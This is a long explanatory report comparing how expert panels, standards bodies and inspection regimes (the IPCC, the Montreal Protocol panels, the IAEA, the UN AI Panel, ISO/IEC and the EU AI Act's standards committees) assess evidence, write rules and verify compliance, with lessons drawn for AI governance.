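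Governments also failed to agree on a budget in Addis Ababa, which left the IPCC in what Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the meeting (2026) calls a "serious funding crisis". The United States, its largest funder, had left in January. At an online session that ended early on 4 December, governments agreed on a budget for 2027 but put off the timetable until a meeting in Singapore in March, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). The IPCC announced that its work could continue, but Vautard called the announcement "misleading" because the work would continue only "under very difficult conditions".

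Jim Skea, who chairs the IPCC, said in April that the panel could publish all three reports by the end of 2028 only if governments chose a timetable before the end of 2026. If he is right, the countries that wanted a later schedule may get one without changing any of the science, simply because governments do not agree on an earlier one. Negotiators in 2028 would then have to use the 2021 and 2022 reports and other sources, such as the UN Environment Programme's annual reports.

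### Experts under the Montreal Protocol and at the IAEA

Under the Montreal Protocol, experts work with less interference. The parties must review the treaty's controls at least every four years, based on scientific, environmental, technical and economic information from three panels they have set up. One panel assesses the state of the ozone layer, and another assesses the effects of ozone loss on health and the environment. The third, the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, assesses substitutes for the controlled chemicals. Governments nominate experts and put questions to the panels, but they do not approve the reports line by line.

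The technology panel relies on committees of specialists in fields such as refrigeration, foams and fire protection. Many members work for companies that make or use the chemicals, because those are the people who know whether a substitute works. In the early 1990s, the committee on halons, a group of gases that put out fires, advised that industrialised countries could meet their essential needs from recycled stocks. Governments followed the advice and allowed those countries no new production for essential uses in 1994.

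An engineer whose employer sells an old chemical has an obvious reason to call the substitute impractical. The committees have some protection against this conflict of interest because their members' employers want different things. A company that has invested in a substitute gains when governments phase out the old chemical, and its engineers can challenge a competitor's claims in technical detail.

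This protection has limits. Methyl bromide is a pesticide that growers used to treat soil, and industrialised countries were due to phase it out by 2005, except for "critical uses" with no feasible alternative. The technical committee assessed each country's requests for exemptions, and its advice shaped the negotiations, but governments made the final decision. They could not agree on a large American request in 2003, so they held a special meeting in 2004 and allowed the United States about 35% of its 1991 consumption.

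At the IAEA, scientists mostly serve as staff or advisers. Its inspectors and laboratory analysts measure nuclear material and test samples, and the agency's Statute forbids them to take instructions from governments. Outside experts advise the Director General through bodies such as the Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation. The Board of Governors can refuse to act on a finding but does not negotiate its wording. But a staff scientist who disagrees with the Director General cannot publish a separate report.

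Unlike IPCC authors, the agency's inspectors also collect their own data, in places that states have agreed to open to them.

### The UN AI Panel

When governments designed the UN AI Panel, they chose not to give themselves the powers they have in the IPCC. The General Assembly created the panel on 26 August 2025, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, to carry out a commitment from the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN agreement. The Secretary-General recommended 40 people from more than 2,600 candidates. The members serve in a personal capacity until February 2029. The resolution that created the panel allows no more than two members of the same nationality or affiliation, so a few countries cannot dominate it as they do the drafting of IPCC summaries.

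The appointment of the UN's AI panel was political. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* records a vote of 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The American representative, who had asked for the vote, called the panel and a related UN dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Ukraine objected to a member Russia had nominated, saying he managed a leading state-owned bank.

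Tony Oweke negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, he describes the bargaining over the panel's design. Developing countries wanted governments to have a loose supervisory link to the panel and more say in nominations. Richer countries opposed any channel through which governments might influence it. Both sides agreed that the panel should be independent of large technology companies, but four of its 40 members work mainly for American ones.

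Governments also left the panel's procedures vague. In the IPCC, a plenary of all member states decides how authors prepare reports and handle conflicts of interest, whereas the resolution on the AI panel left open how the panel would settle its rules. The United Kingdom asked the panel's members to agree among themselves how they would use evidence and deal with disagreements, and to publish the result. Leaving these choices to the scientists gives them more freedom than IPCC authors have, but governments can more easily attack a method they never agreed to.

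The panel first met in March 2026 and published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July, less than five months after its appointment. The report's seven parts cover subjects from AI science and the economy to security and child safety. Its central warning is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. It also describes a dilemma for policymakers, who need evidence to govern AI well but may get clear evidence too late to act. The next annual report is due for a UN meeting in May 2027. The panel can also issue thematic briefs between annual reports, and it published one in September 2026. Oweke notes that these briefs receive less scientific scrutiny.

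An older project, the International AI Safety Report, works in a similar way with a smaller group of governments. It grew out of a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, leads the roughly 100 experts who write it. About 30 countries, the European Union, the UN and the OECD nominate advisers who comment on drafts, but the writers decide what goes in. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Because AI was changing too fast for a yearly report, the writers also published two short updates in late 2025.

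Bengio also sits on the UN panel, and he and the journalist Maria Ressa signed the message that accompanied its first report. The two reports overlap, but the safety report focuses on the risks of general-purpose AI, while the UN panel must also cover benefits and the concerns of developing countries. The safety report has had political trouble despite its smaller membership. The United States took part in the first edition but did not back the second.

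### Would government approval help?

No government has approved the UN AI Panel's warning about safeguards, so none has to explain why it is not acting on the warning. The United States, which opposed the panel from the start, can treat the report as the opinion of 40 people. Line-by-line approval would make that harder for any government that took part.

It would also force officials to study the text. IPCC delegations use the review of drafts to work out their national positions, and they have at least eight weeks for the main review. The UN AI Panel published its report five days before governments met in Geneva to discuss AI governance. Few ministries had probably done more than read the executive summary by then.

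But the ozone panels have had great influence without line-by-line approval, so approval cannot be the only way to make governments listen. The parties to the Montreal Protocol had already promised to review their controls regularly, and the adjustment clause let them turn a finding into a binding limit within months. When the panels report that a substitute is ready, the parties therefore have to decide whether to change the controls. No treaty obliges governments to respond to the UN AI Panel's findings, and line-by-line approval would not create that obligation.

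Governments could probably approve a short AI report within a year, although the usual argument against approval is that it is too slow for AI. The first IPCC assessment took only 21 months from the panel's opening session to the final report in August 1990, and governments approved it too, though less formally. The sixth took almost seven and a half years, but the pandemic delayed it, and later cycles have had more research to cover and more reports to write than the first. Under the IPCC's current rules, the minimum periods for the two main reviews add up to only 14 weeks. A year would also leave time for another round of written comments and a week-long session.

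They could do so only if they wanted to finish, and the timetable dispute shows what happens when some don't. The first assessment nearly failed for the same reason. Hughes quotes an account of its last session, which ended at four in the morning with most delegates at the front of the hall, shouting at each other. An AI panel that needed approval for each annual report would face that risk every year.

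Approval would also change the content of the reports. For example, a government that wanted to protect its AI companies could propose changing the warning that safeguards "cannot keep pace" with capabilities to "may not always keep pace", and the authors would struggle to reject this as inaccurate. The IPCC's rules partly address this problem by allowing governments that fail to reach consensus to have their differing views recorded instead of blocking the text. An AI panel could do this more freely, printing the scientists' sentence with the objections beneath it.

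Independence looks like the better choice for a young panel on a fast-moving subject. Instead of editing findings they mistrust, governments could ask the panel precise questions, as the ozone treaty's parties do, and promise to discuss the answers.

### Evidence inside companies

Universities and public agencies measure air temperature and sea level, so climate scientists do not need oil companies for this data, and other researchers can check it. Scientists who assess frontier AI, however, depend on its developers, who hold most of the test results.

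Under the IPCC's rules, authors rely mainly on published research, and reviewers can ask to see any unpublished material that a draft cites. An AI panel with the same rule could not use a confidential safety test unless the company let reviewers see it. Without the rule, readers would have to trust the panel's account of evidence they cannot check.

The published research may also be skewed. Oweke points out that industry funds much AI research, which favours commercial applications over studies of AI's effects on society, and that some companies have been accused of suppressing unfavourable work by their own employees. The UN AI Panel's mandate is to synthesise existing research, so its members cannot include results that companies have decided not to publish.

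The four members from technology companies know how developers build and test models, so they might help as industry engineers did with ozone. But confidentiality duties to their employers could stop them from sharing the most useful results. The companies' interests also differ. Some companies in the ozone committees stood to profit from a finding that a chemical was replaceable, whereas few AI companies would profit from a finding that frontier models in general are too dangerous to release, although a developer might welcome criticism of a rival's model.

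IAEA staff avoid this dependence because states have given them a right of access, which neither the UN AI Panel nor the International AI Safety Report has. Such a right would also ease the dilemma the UN panel described. A developer may learn that its model has a dangerous ability months before outside researchers can show it, and scientists with access to the tests could warn governments during those months.

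## Who writes technical standards, and when do they become binding?

Even if developers had to hand over their test results, governments would need a common testing method, because nobody can compare results from companies that measure the same ability differently. Technical standards bodies routinely write such methods. ISO and IEC standards are voluntary, but governments often base laws on them, and the drafters have then in effect written part of the law.

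### From proposal to publication

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation of any size should set up, run and improve a management system for the AI it provides or uses, according to Genorma's catalogue entry, *ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2023). In practice this means assigning responsibilities, assessing risks and keeping records. The standard sets no limit on what an AI system may do. A joint ISO and IEC committee called SC 42 wrote it. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), the US member of ISO, runs the committee's secretariat.

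A company cannot propose a standard to ISO directly. It has to persuade a national standards body or another body with the right to propose, such as the secretariat of the relevant committee or an organisation in formal liaison with it. The committee's national members then vote, and at least five of them must support the project by naming experts. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) points out that ISO and IEC therefore respond to their members' proposals rather than setting their own agenda. Even when a subject matters a great deal to the public, there may be no national body willing to propose a standard on it.

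An approved project goes through the stages below. The ballot lengths come from Standard Norge's *Opplæringstrinn II*, a training course by Norway's standards body.

| Stage | What happens | Usual length of the ballot |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | The committee's national members decide whether to start | 12 weeks |
| Preparation | A working group of experts writes a draft | No ballot |
| Committee | National members comment and look for consensus | 8 to 16 weeks, but the committee can skip this stage |
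| Enquiry | All national bodies vote, after collecting comments at home | 12 weeks, after 8 weeks for translation |
| Approval | National bodies vote yes or no on a final draft | 8 weeks, but ISO skips this stage by default |

Drafting takes up most of the remaining time. Committees can choose from several tracks, including 18, 24 and 36 months from approved proposal to publication, according to an ISO handbook (2020). A project that skips every optional stage can finish in about nine months.

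In the United Kingdom, the public could comment on the enquiry draft of ISO/IEC 42001 until 2 January 2023, according to the AI Standards Hub (2022). OpenAI had released ChatGPT about a month earlier. The final draft came out in September 2023, and ISO and IEC published the standard on 18 December, almost a year after comments closed. A delay that long does little harm to a standard about responsibilities and records, but a test of frontier models' abilities could be out of date by the time it is published. Committees typically revise a standard every five years, although they can start earlier.

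National bodies appoint the experts in a working group, but the experts take part in a personal capacity. ISO and IEC do not pay them. Their employers usually cover their time and travel, and project guidance that ANSI distributes lists time and money as a challenge for these volunteers. A large AI company can cover these expenses more easily than a university department can.

The editor of a draft also has some influence, because everyone else has to react to the editor's wording. A Microsoft employee edited ISO/IEC 42001, according to *Bias baked in* (2025) by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying in the EU. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in AI standard-setting for a long time, told the group that companies often submit their internal policies as material for a draft. A company can more easily follow a standard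 that is close to its existing policy.

### Which countries gain most from international standards?

Because national bodies appoint the experts and cast the votes, a country's influence depends partly on how well its standards system works at home. The political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli made this argument in *The New Global Rulers* (2011). They studied ISO and IEC, which by their count produce about 85% of international product standards, and the International Accounting Standards Board, which writes rules for company accounts.

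Büthe and Mattli argued that a national system should, above all, tell domestic companies about international proposals early, while the text is still easy to change, and combine their views into one position. In most European countries, a single national body does both jobs for product standards. In the United States, hundreds of organisations write standards, often in competition, and ANSI coordinates them only loosely.

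To test the argument, they asked companies in several industries in the United States and Europe how early the companies learned of proposals for new international standards and how successfully they influenced the result. American companies reported hearing later and having less success than European ones.

A second survey found the opposite pattern in accounting, where the United States had one strong national standard-setter, Europe's arrangements were fragmented, and the Americans had more influence. The size of the American economy cannot explain both results. But the evidence has weaknesses, since companies may misjudge their own influence and accounting differs from product standards in other ways.

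AI standards complicate this account because a multinational company can join the national body of every country where it has an office. One expert told Corporate Europe Observatory about a meeting where people from seven countries voiced similar opinions, and added, "you realise they all have the same line manager." A company that can do this depends less on a well-organised system at home. Smaller companies still depend on one national body, so Büthe and Mattli's finding probably fits them better.

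### How trade law gives a standard force

The World Trade Organization (WTO) Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, which took effect in 1995, binds every WTO member. Under Article 2.4, a government that regulates a product must use any relevant international standard as a basis for its rules, unless the standard would be an ineffective or inappropriate way to meet a legitimate objective, such as protecting health. Under Article 2.5, if a regulation with such an objective follows the international standard, WTO judges presume that it creates no unnecessary obstacle to trade, and a complaining country must prove otherwise.

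A dispute over tinned sardines showed this effect. EU law reserved the name "sardines" for one species, found mainly in European waters. An international food standard allowed companies to sell related species as sardines if the label distinguished them, for example by country. Peru, which exported one of those species, challenged the EU law at the WTO and won in 2002. The WTO's Appellate Body found that the EU had not based its rule on the standard and that the standard would have protected consumers adequately. It also rejected the EU's argument that only standards adopted by consensus count. The EU then changed its law.

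This rule constrains governments that regulate but does not require any government to regulate. An international standard for testing AI models could therefore limit how far a country's compulsory tests depart from it, but a country with no compulsory tests would not break the rule. The agreement covers goods, so it applies to an AI system inside a medical device. A chatbot that people use over the internet looks more like a service, and WTO rules on standards for services are weaker.

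Enforcement is also uncertain. Another government has to bring a complaint, and the WTO's Appellate Body stopped hearing cases in December 2019 because the United States had blocked the appointment of new judges. A government that loses can now often prevent a final ruling by appealing, since the Appellate Body cannot hear the appeal.

The WTO keeps no list of approved standards bodies. In a 2012 case about "dolphin-safe" labels on tuna, its Appellate Body ruled that a standards body must be open to all WTO members for its standards to count as international. This would exclude a group of governments that admitted new members only by invitation, but probably not ISO or IEC.

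### Harmonised standards and the AI Act

The EU gives some standards a more direct legal effect. Since 1985, its product laws have set out essential requirements and left the technical details to European standards bodies. The European Commission, the EU's executive, asks one of these bodies for a standard, checks the finished text against the law and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal, which makes it a harmonised standard. Authorities then assume that a company following the standard meets the legal requirements it covers, which is known as a "presumption of conformity". A company can comply in another way, but it has to show that its method meets those requirements.

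Private bodies write harmonised standards, but the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2016 that these standards are part of EU law. In 2024 it decided that the public interest in free access to them overrides the commercial interest in selling them.

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, uses this method for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or controls critical infrastructure. CEN and CENELEC, the European counterparts of ISO and IEC, set up a joint AI committee, JTC 21, in 2021. In May 2023, the Commission asked them for standards on subjects including risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, records that the two bodies missed the original April 2025 deadline and an extended one in August.

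Part of the delay came from a dispute over whether ISO/IEC 42001 could serve as the quality management standard. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, large American technology companies pushed for it, and the argument held up work for more than a year. The European Commission eventually ruled the standard unsuitable because it deals with risks to an organisation's objectives, whereas the AI Act deals with risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. If another country challenged this decision at the WTO, the EU could argue that the international standard was an inappropriate way to protect those rights.

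In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found other problems with their level of technical detail and how they fitted together. Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected large technology companies of slowing the work on purpose, but this is unconfirmed, and the committee had plenty of ordinary reasons to be late.

In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided to speed up standards development by letting a committee publish a draft without the usual final vote if national bodies supported it at the enquiry stage. Any comments would then have to wait for the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The first standard to be completed seems not to have taken this shortcut, since a catalogue record in iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) shows a formal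 vote that closed in June 2026.

The EU AI Act's main rules for high-risk systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but companies did not have the standards they needed. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to several digital laws. Under its AI proposal, the rules would have applied once the Commission confirmed that standards or other support were available, or on a set date at the latest, so the standards committee's pace would have helped determine when they took effect.

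The European Parliament and the Council, which represents member governments, chose fixed dates instead. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the rules for uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and law enforcement will apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. Those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts will apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026).

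The amended law gives the late standards as one reason for the change. JTC 21 has no power to postpone legislation, but its delay helped cause a postponement that benefited every company the rules would have covered.

As of December 2026, the AI Act still has only one harmonised standard, EN 18286 on quality management. The Commission cited it in October, about three months after CEN and CENELEC adopted it. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) notes that the standard gives a presumption of conformity only with Article 17 of the Act, which covers quality management.

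Drafts on risk management, cybersecurity and record-keeping went out for enquiry in May. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* gives 30 May 2027 as the planned publication date for the draft covering record-keeping. If the Commission again needs three months to cite it, companies will have about three months before the first high-risk rules apply. Any further delay would shorten that time, because the new dates for the rules no longer depend on the standards.

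### Who sits on the committees?

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members. Under their code of conduct, participants may not reveal the names of other participants or their employers without consent. The Commission can see a list of participants, but it gives only each person's name and the national body that appointed them.

Corporate Europe Observatory tried to fill this gap by searching LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee, then adding a few from other online sources. It found 143. Of these, 54 worked for corporations and 24 for consultancies, together 55% of the total. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society. More than half of the corporate representatives worked for European companies and nearly a quarter for American ones. Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Huawei had four each.

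The group acknowledged that its list was incomplete, but saw no reason to think that some kinds of member were more likely than others to mention the committee online. That assumption is doubtful, because a consultant who sells advice on the AI Act has a good reason to advertise a seat on the committee, whereas a civil servant may have none. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) puts the membership at more than 300, so the search probably missed over half of it. On a committee of exactly 300, the share of members from companies and consultancies would be 26% if the 78 the search found were the only ones, and 78% if all the missing members were also from companies and consultancies.

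A March 2025 questionnaire within JTC 21 found instead that civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the members, according to the Commission. But the Commission does not say how many people answered, and the results are on a platform closed to the public. The two counts may also have used different categories, since a self-employed consultant could be classed as independent in one and as a consultant in the other. Neither count is enough to establish whether companies have a majority.

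Some of the national committees that choose countries' positions in JTC 21 do publish their members, and Corporate Europe Observatory's counts from these lists are more reliable. Industry supplied 30 of the 52 members in the Netherlands and more than half of the 89 in the United Kingdom, whose standards body still takes part in European work. Two of the UK members came from civil society. Companies also made up more than half of the French committee.

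Even an accurate membership list would not show who writes the standards. An officer on one national committee told the group that about twenty people follow the work in practice and no more than five do the writing. A few active experts from one company could therefore have more influence than a dozen members who rarely attend.

The Commission defends industry's role by arguing that companies know how AI systems work, which is necessary for turning legal requirements into technical specifications, and that they are the main users of the results. It also rejected a proposal to apply the conflict-of-interest rules it uses for its own expert groups, because those rules would exclude anyone who works for a provider of AI systems.

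This is a good argument for including company engineers, as the ozone treaty's technical committees did. Companies' interests in JTC 21 also differ. A group that represents small businesses, whose interests differ from Microsoft's, leads the working group responsible for the standards on quality management and risk. But the need for expertise does not justify secrecy about who employs the experts, because disclosing an engineer's employer or a consultant's client would not reduce their expertise.

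Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. On 25 November, the Ombudsman found no maladministration and judged that the Commission properly reviews the substance of standards before it approves them (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). She encouraged the Commission to press standards bodies to be more open, but her suggestions do not bind the Commission or the standards bodies.

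### The code of practice for general-purpose AI

The EU took a different approach for general-purpose models, the category that includes frontier AI. The AI Act provides for a code of practice that developers can use to show they meet their obligations until a harmonised standard exists. The Commission's AI Office organised the drafting and appointed independent chairs and vice-chairs, many of them academics, to write the text. Almost 1,000 organisations and individuals expressed interest in taking part. The chairs began work in September 2024, circulated three drafts for comment and finished in July 2025.

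That took a little over nine months, whereas more than three years passed between the Commission's request for high-risk standards and the adoption of the first one. The tasks differed, since a harmonised standard has to be precise enough for thousands of different companies to apply. But the chairs, unlike a standards committee, also did not need the participants' consensus. They had to consider comments, but no company could hold up the text by objecting.

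Companies still had better access than other participants. The developers of general-purpose models had their own workshops with the chairs, which Corporate Europe Observatory criticised in its report on standards. In a later report on the code, it and another campaign group, LobbyControl, concluded that large technology companies had "structural advantages" from early on, according to Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants to water down ambitions*.

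Developers could also refuse to sign the finished code. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, Meta did not, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that does not sign must still obey the AI Act, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models that break it. Signing makes it easier to show compliance but gives no presumption of conformity. Only a harmonised standard could give that presumption, and by October 2026 the Commission had not requested one for these models.

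### Can a standards committee decide what risk is acceptable?

Article 9 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to reduce risks until the remaining risk is "acceptable", but does not specify how much risk that is. That decision has therefore passed to the people drafting the risk management standard.

Suppose a company sells software that screens job applicants. In a test, it wrongly rejects 4% of qualified men and 6% of qualified women. A standard can specify how many people such a test needs. With 500 in each group, the margin of error on the gap is about 2.7 percentage points, so the two-point gap could easily be chance. With 5,000 in each group, the margin falls to about 0.9 points, and chance is unlikely to explain the gap. Statisticians can settle the sample size with their expertise, but not whether a two-point gap is acceptable, or whether the company may close it by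 rejecting more qualified men.

Committees have long made some judgements of this kind. Limiting how hot the outside of a toaster may get, for example, means deciding how many burns are tolerable. But nearly everyone agrees that burns are bad, and the people who get burned are the toaster makers' own customers. Hiring software is different because there is serious disagreement about what fair treatment requires, and the applicants it rejects are not its customers. JTC 21's chair at the time, Sebastian Hallensleben, also told Corporate Europe Observatory that standards tend to focus on processes, which makes it harder to enforce a particular outcome. A company could follow every required step for detecting bias and still sell a biased system.

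A committee can also make a choice about values without noticing. An expert who sat on both SC 42 and JTC 21 told the group that nobody in SC 42 had challenged ISO's definition of risk until the European work began. Under that definition, the expert said, companies could have weighed people's rights against profit. The definition looked like a point of terminology, but it would have changed the protection that the law gave.

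If a standard does not set a limit, the company usually does. The code of practice explicitly leaves signatories to define their own criteria for deciding whether a model's most serious risks are acceptable, though they must justify those criteria to the AI Office. This is better than an unexplained decision, but the developer still makes the first judgement about a risk that other people bear.

Standards bodies are well suited to deciding how to measure a risk, but institutions that answer to the public should decide how much risk people must accept. Karen Yeung and her co-author Shaw similarly want the Commission to take charge of politically disputed standards by issuing "common specifications", according to the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*. The AI Act already allows this where suitable standards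 are missing. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to use the power but would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

No international body has a comparable power over AI. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes* suggests that a group of like-minded governments would be well suited to setting safety thresholds for frontier models, because thresholds reflect values and appetite for risk, while worldwide bodies would be better placed to agree on technical interfaces. A smaller group could probably agree on a threshold sooner. But if the group were closed to other countries, its standard would fail the WTO's openness test, and trade law would not require governments outside the group to base their own rules on it.

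## Who checks that the rules are kept?

If governments agreed on a safety threshold for frontier models, they would still have to find out whether developers respected it. States had the same problem with nuclear weapons, and the IAEA safeguards they set up are among the most intrusive inspections that governments routinely accept. The Paris Agreement requires much less of its parties, and ISO leaves checking to private auditors.

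### How nuclear inspectors balance the books

Under the NPT, every state without nuclear weapons must sign a safeguards agreement that covers all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities. The model text that the IAEA uses for these agreements splits the work between the state and the agency:

1. The state describes the design of each plant and reports what nuclear material it holds.
2. The plant's operator records what comes in and goes out, and regularly measures what is left. The state sends these accounts to the agency.
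3. Inspectors compare the accounts with the plant's own records, then count, weigh and sample the material themselves.
4. The agency works out how much material is missing, if any, and how accurate that number is.

The missing amount is called "material unaccounted for", or MUF. The IAEA's safeguards glossary gives the formula:

MUF = *PB* + *X* − *Y* − *PE*

*PB* is the opening stock, *X* is everything added, such as receipts, *Y* is everything removed, such as shipments, and *PE* is the closing stock. A plant that starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg and ships 7,900 kg should have 600 kg left. If it measures only 590 kg, 10 kg is unaccounted for.

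Whether 10 kg is alarming depends partly on how much material it takes to make a bomb. The agency uses a measure called a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make one nuclear explosive. For plutonium this is 8 kg, and for highly enriched uranium it is an amount containing 25 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction.

The amount of material unaccounted for (MUF) also depends on how well the plant can measure. Inspectors can count sealed fuel assemblies, so the MUF in a store of these should be zero. A reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from used fuel, handles the plutonium as liquid and powder. Some sticks to the pipes, and every measurement is slightly off. The agency expects an error of 1% (one standard deviation) for such a plant, compared with 0.2% for a uranium enrichment plant.

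For a plant that handles 8,000 kg a year, a 1% measurement error is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. The missing 10 kg is well within that error, so inspectors could not tell from the books alone whether someone had taken it or the plant had mismeasured. Inspectors who accepted a 5% risk of a false alarm would have a 95% chance of noticing a loss only if it reached about 3.3 standard deviations, or 263 kg. The agency derived its 1% from experience in the 1970s, and a modern plant may do better, but an error of 0.5% would still be 40 kg.

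Inspectors therefore supplement the accounts with cameras and with seals that show whether anyone has opened a container. These reveal movements between visits even when the measurements are imprecise. The agency also plans its visits around how quickly a state could turn each material into bomb parts. The glossary's estimate is seven to ten days for plutonium metal, one to three months for plutonium still in used fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium.

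The model agreement restricts the inspectors too. A state may reject an individual inspector, although the Board of Governors can take up repeated refusals. The agency may ask only for the information it needs, and a state can require inspectors to read its most sensitive design documents on its own premises. The agency must protect commercial secrets and may not publish details of what it finds, but it can give the Board the information needed to judge a case.

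The Board can report a state to the Security Council if the agency "is not able to verify" that no material has been diverted. It does not have to prove that diversion took place. This puts pressure on states to cooperate, because a state that keeps inspectors out can still be reported.

The NPT does not require the five nuclear powers it recognises, including the United States and China, to accept safeguards, though all five have volunteered some civilian sites for inspection. An AI agreement with the same exception would exempt the two countries where companies develop almost all frontier models. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles is a closer precedent in this respect, because it let the United States and the Soviet Union inspect each other's missile sites.

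### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Accounting can show that declared material is missing, but not that a state has material it never declared. Before the Gulf War of 1991, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Tuwaitha, a nuclear research centre near Baghdad, and reported nothing missing. After the war, the Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in Iraq, and they discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium for weapons. Some of the secret work had taken place at Tuwaitha, in buildings the routine inspections did not cover.

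The Board responded in May 1997 by approving the Model Additional Protocol, which a state can add to its safeguards agreement. A state that adds it must also report on activities that may involve no nuclear material, such as making parts for enrichment machines. Inspectors can visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours for a building on a site they are already inspecting. They can also wipe surfaces for dust, since a few particles of enriched uranium may reveal past work.

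Under the International Atomic Energy Agency's Additional Protocol, inspectors look for signs that a state has left something out of its declaration, as well as for errors in what it declared. The protocol is voluntary and is in force in more than 140 states. Iran signed it in 2003 but never ratified it, and has applied it only for limited periods.

### What inspectors could see in Iran

The longest of those periods began in January 2016 under a deal with six powers. Iran accepted extra inspections and limits on its nuclear programme, and in return the other parties lifted sanctions. *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) recounts how the United States left the deal in 2018 and reimposed its own sanctions. Iran then exceeded the limits step by step, and in February 2021 it stopped applying the protocol. Inspectors could still measure uranium at the declared enrichment plants but could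 no longer follow the production of centrifuges, the machines that enrich it.

On 12 June 2025 the Board voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, to find Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, mainly because Iran had not explained traces of uranium at places it had never declared. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and on 22 June the United States bombed the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow and a nuclear site at Isfahan. Iran suspended cooperation with the agency, whose inspectors left in early July.

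The agency estimates that when the attacks began, Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. That contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Inspectors returned in late August, and by November they had made about a dozen visits to undamaged sites, such as the power reactor at Bushehr. They had not entered the bombed sites, so they did not know how much of the 60% uranium had survived or where it was. The agency normally checks such material every month. Satellite images showed vehicles and building work, but could not show what was in the tunnels.

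On 20 November the Board demanded an account of the stockpile, and Iran ended an access arrangement it had made with the agency in September. In February 2026 the agency reported that it still could not give the stockpile's size, composition or location. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again at the end of that month.

The agency cannot punish a state, and Wasil concludes that enforcement often depends on what individual governments, especially the most powerful, want. The 2015 Iran deal had an unusual way to stop a Security Council veto from blocking sanctions. If a party complained of a serious breach, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote and so bring the sanctions back. France, Germany and the United Kingdom complained in August 2025, weeks before the provision expired, and the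 sanctions returned in September, though Russia and China refuse to recognise them.

A clause like this could also work in an AI agreement if the states include it at the start, when they all want the deal, and if there is a benefit to take away. The military attacks needed no approval from the Council or the Board, but they left inspectors knowing less about Iran's uranium than before.

### Reviews without penalties

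Under the Paris Agreement, every party must report its emissions and its progress towards its own target every two years. The first reports were due at the end of 2024, and the second are due at the end of 2026. Experts nominated by governments then review each report. They question the government and list improvements it should make, but they are not allowed to judge whether its target is adequate. Other governments can then question the government in an open session.

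These experts take no measurements themselves. Suppose a country reports that it burned 40 million tonnes of coal and emitted 100 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, or 2.5 tonnes per tonne of coal. If its energy statistics show 44 million tonnes of coal, which would mean 110 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, the experts can ask why the figures differ. They cannot enter a power station to find out which is right.

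Under the Paris Agreement, a committee of 12 can review a party that fails to report. The committee must be "non-adversarial and non-punitive", so it can offer advice, help the party draw up a plan, or state publicly that the party has not met its obligation. This suits a treaty in which governments set their own targets and are held to them mainly by publicity.

AI developers also write their own safety policies and report on them, and outsiders have begun to review the reports in a similar way. In May 2026, METR, a Californian non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed a risk report by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its models, which METR thought was weak evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

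A review like this can expose a poor argument without access to secrets. But the reviewer can only work with what the company reports, and METR could not require Anthropic to correct anything.

### Auditors chosen by the companies they audit

ISO publishes standards but does not certify anyone. A company that wants a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, hires a certification body, usually a private firm. The certification body's auditors read the company's documents, interview staff and look at records. They return every year, and the company needs a new full audit every three years. An accreditation body, normally one per country, checks that the certification bodies are competent and impartial.

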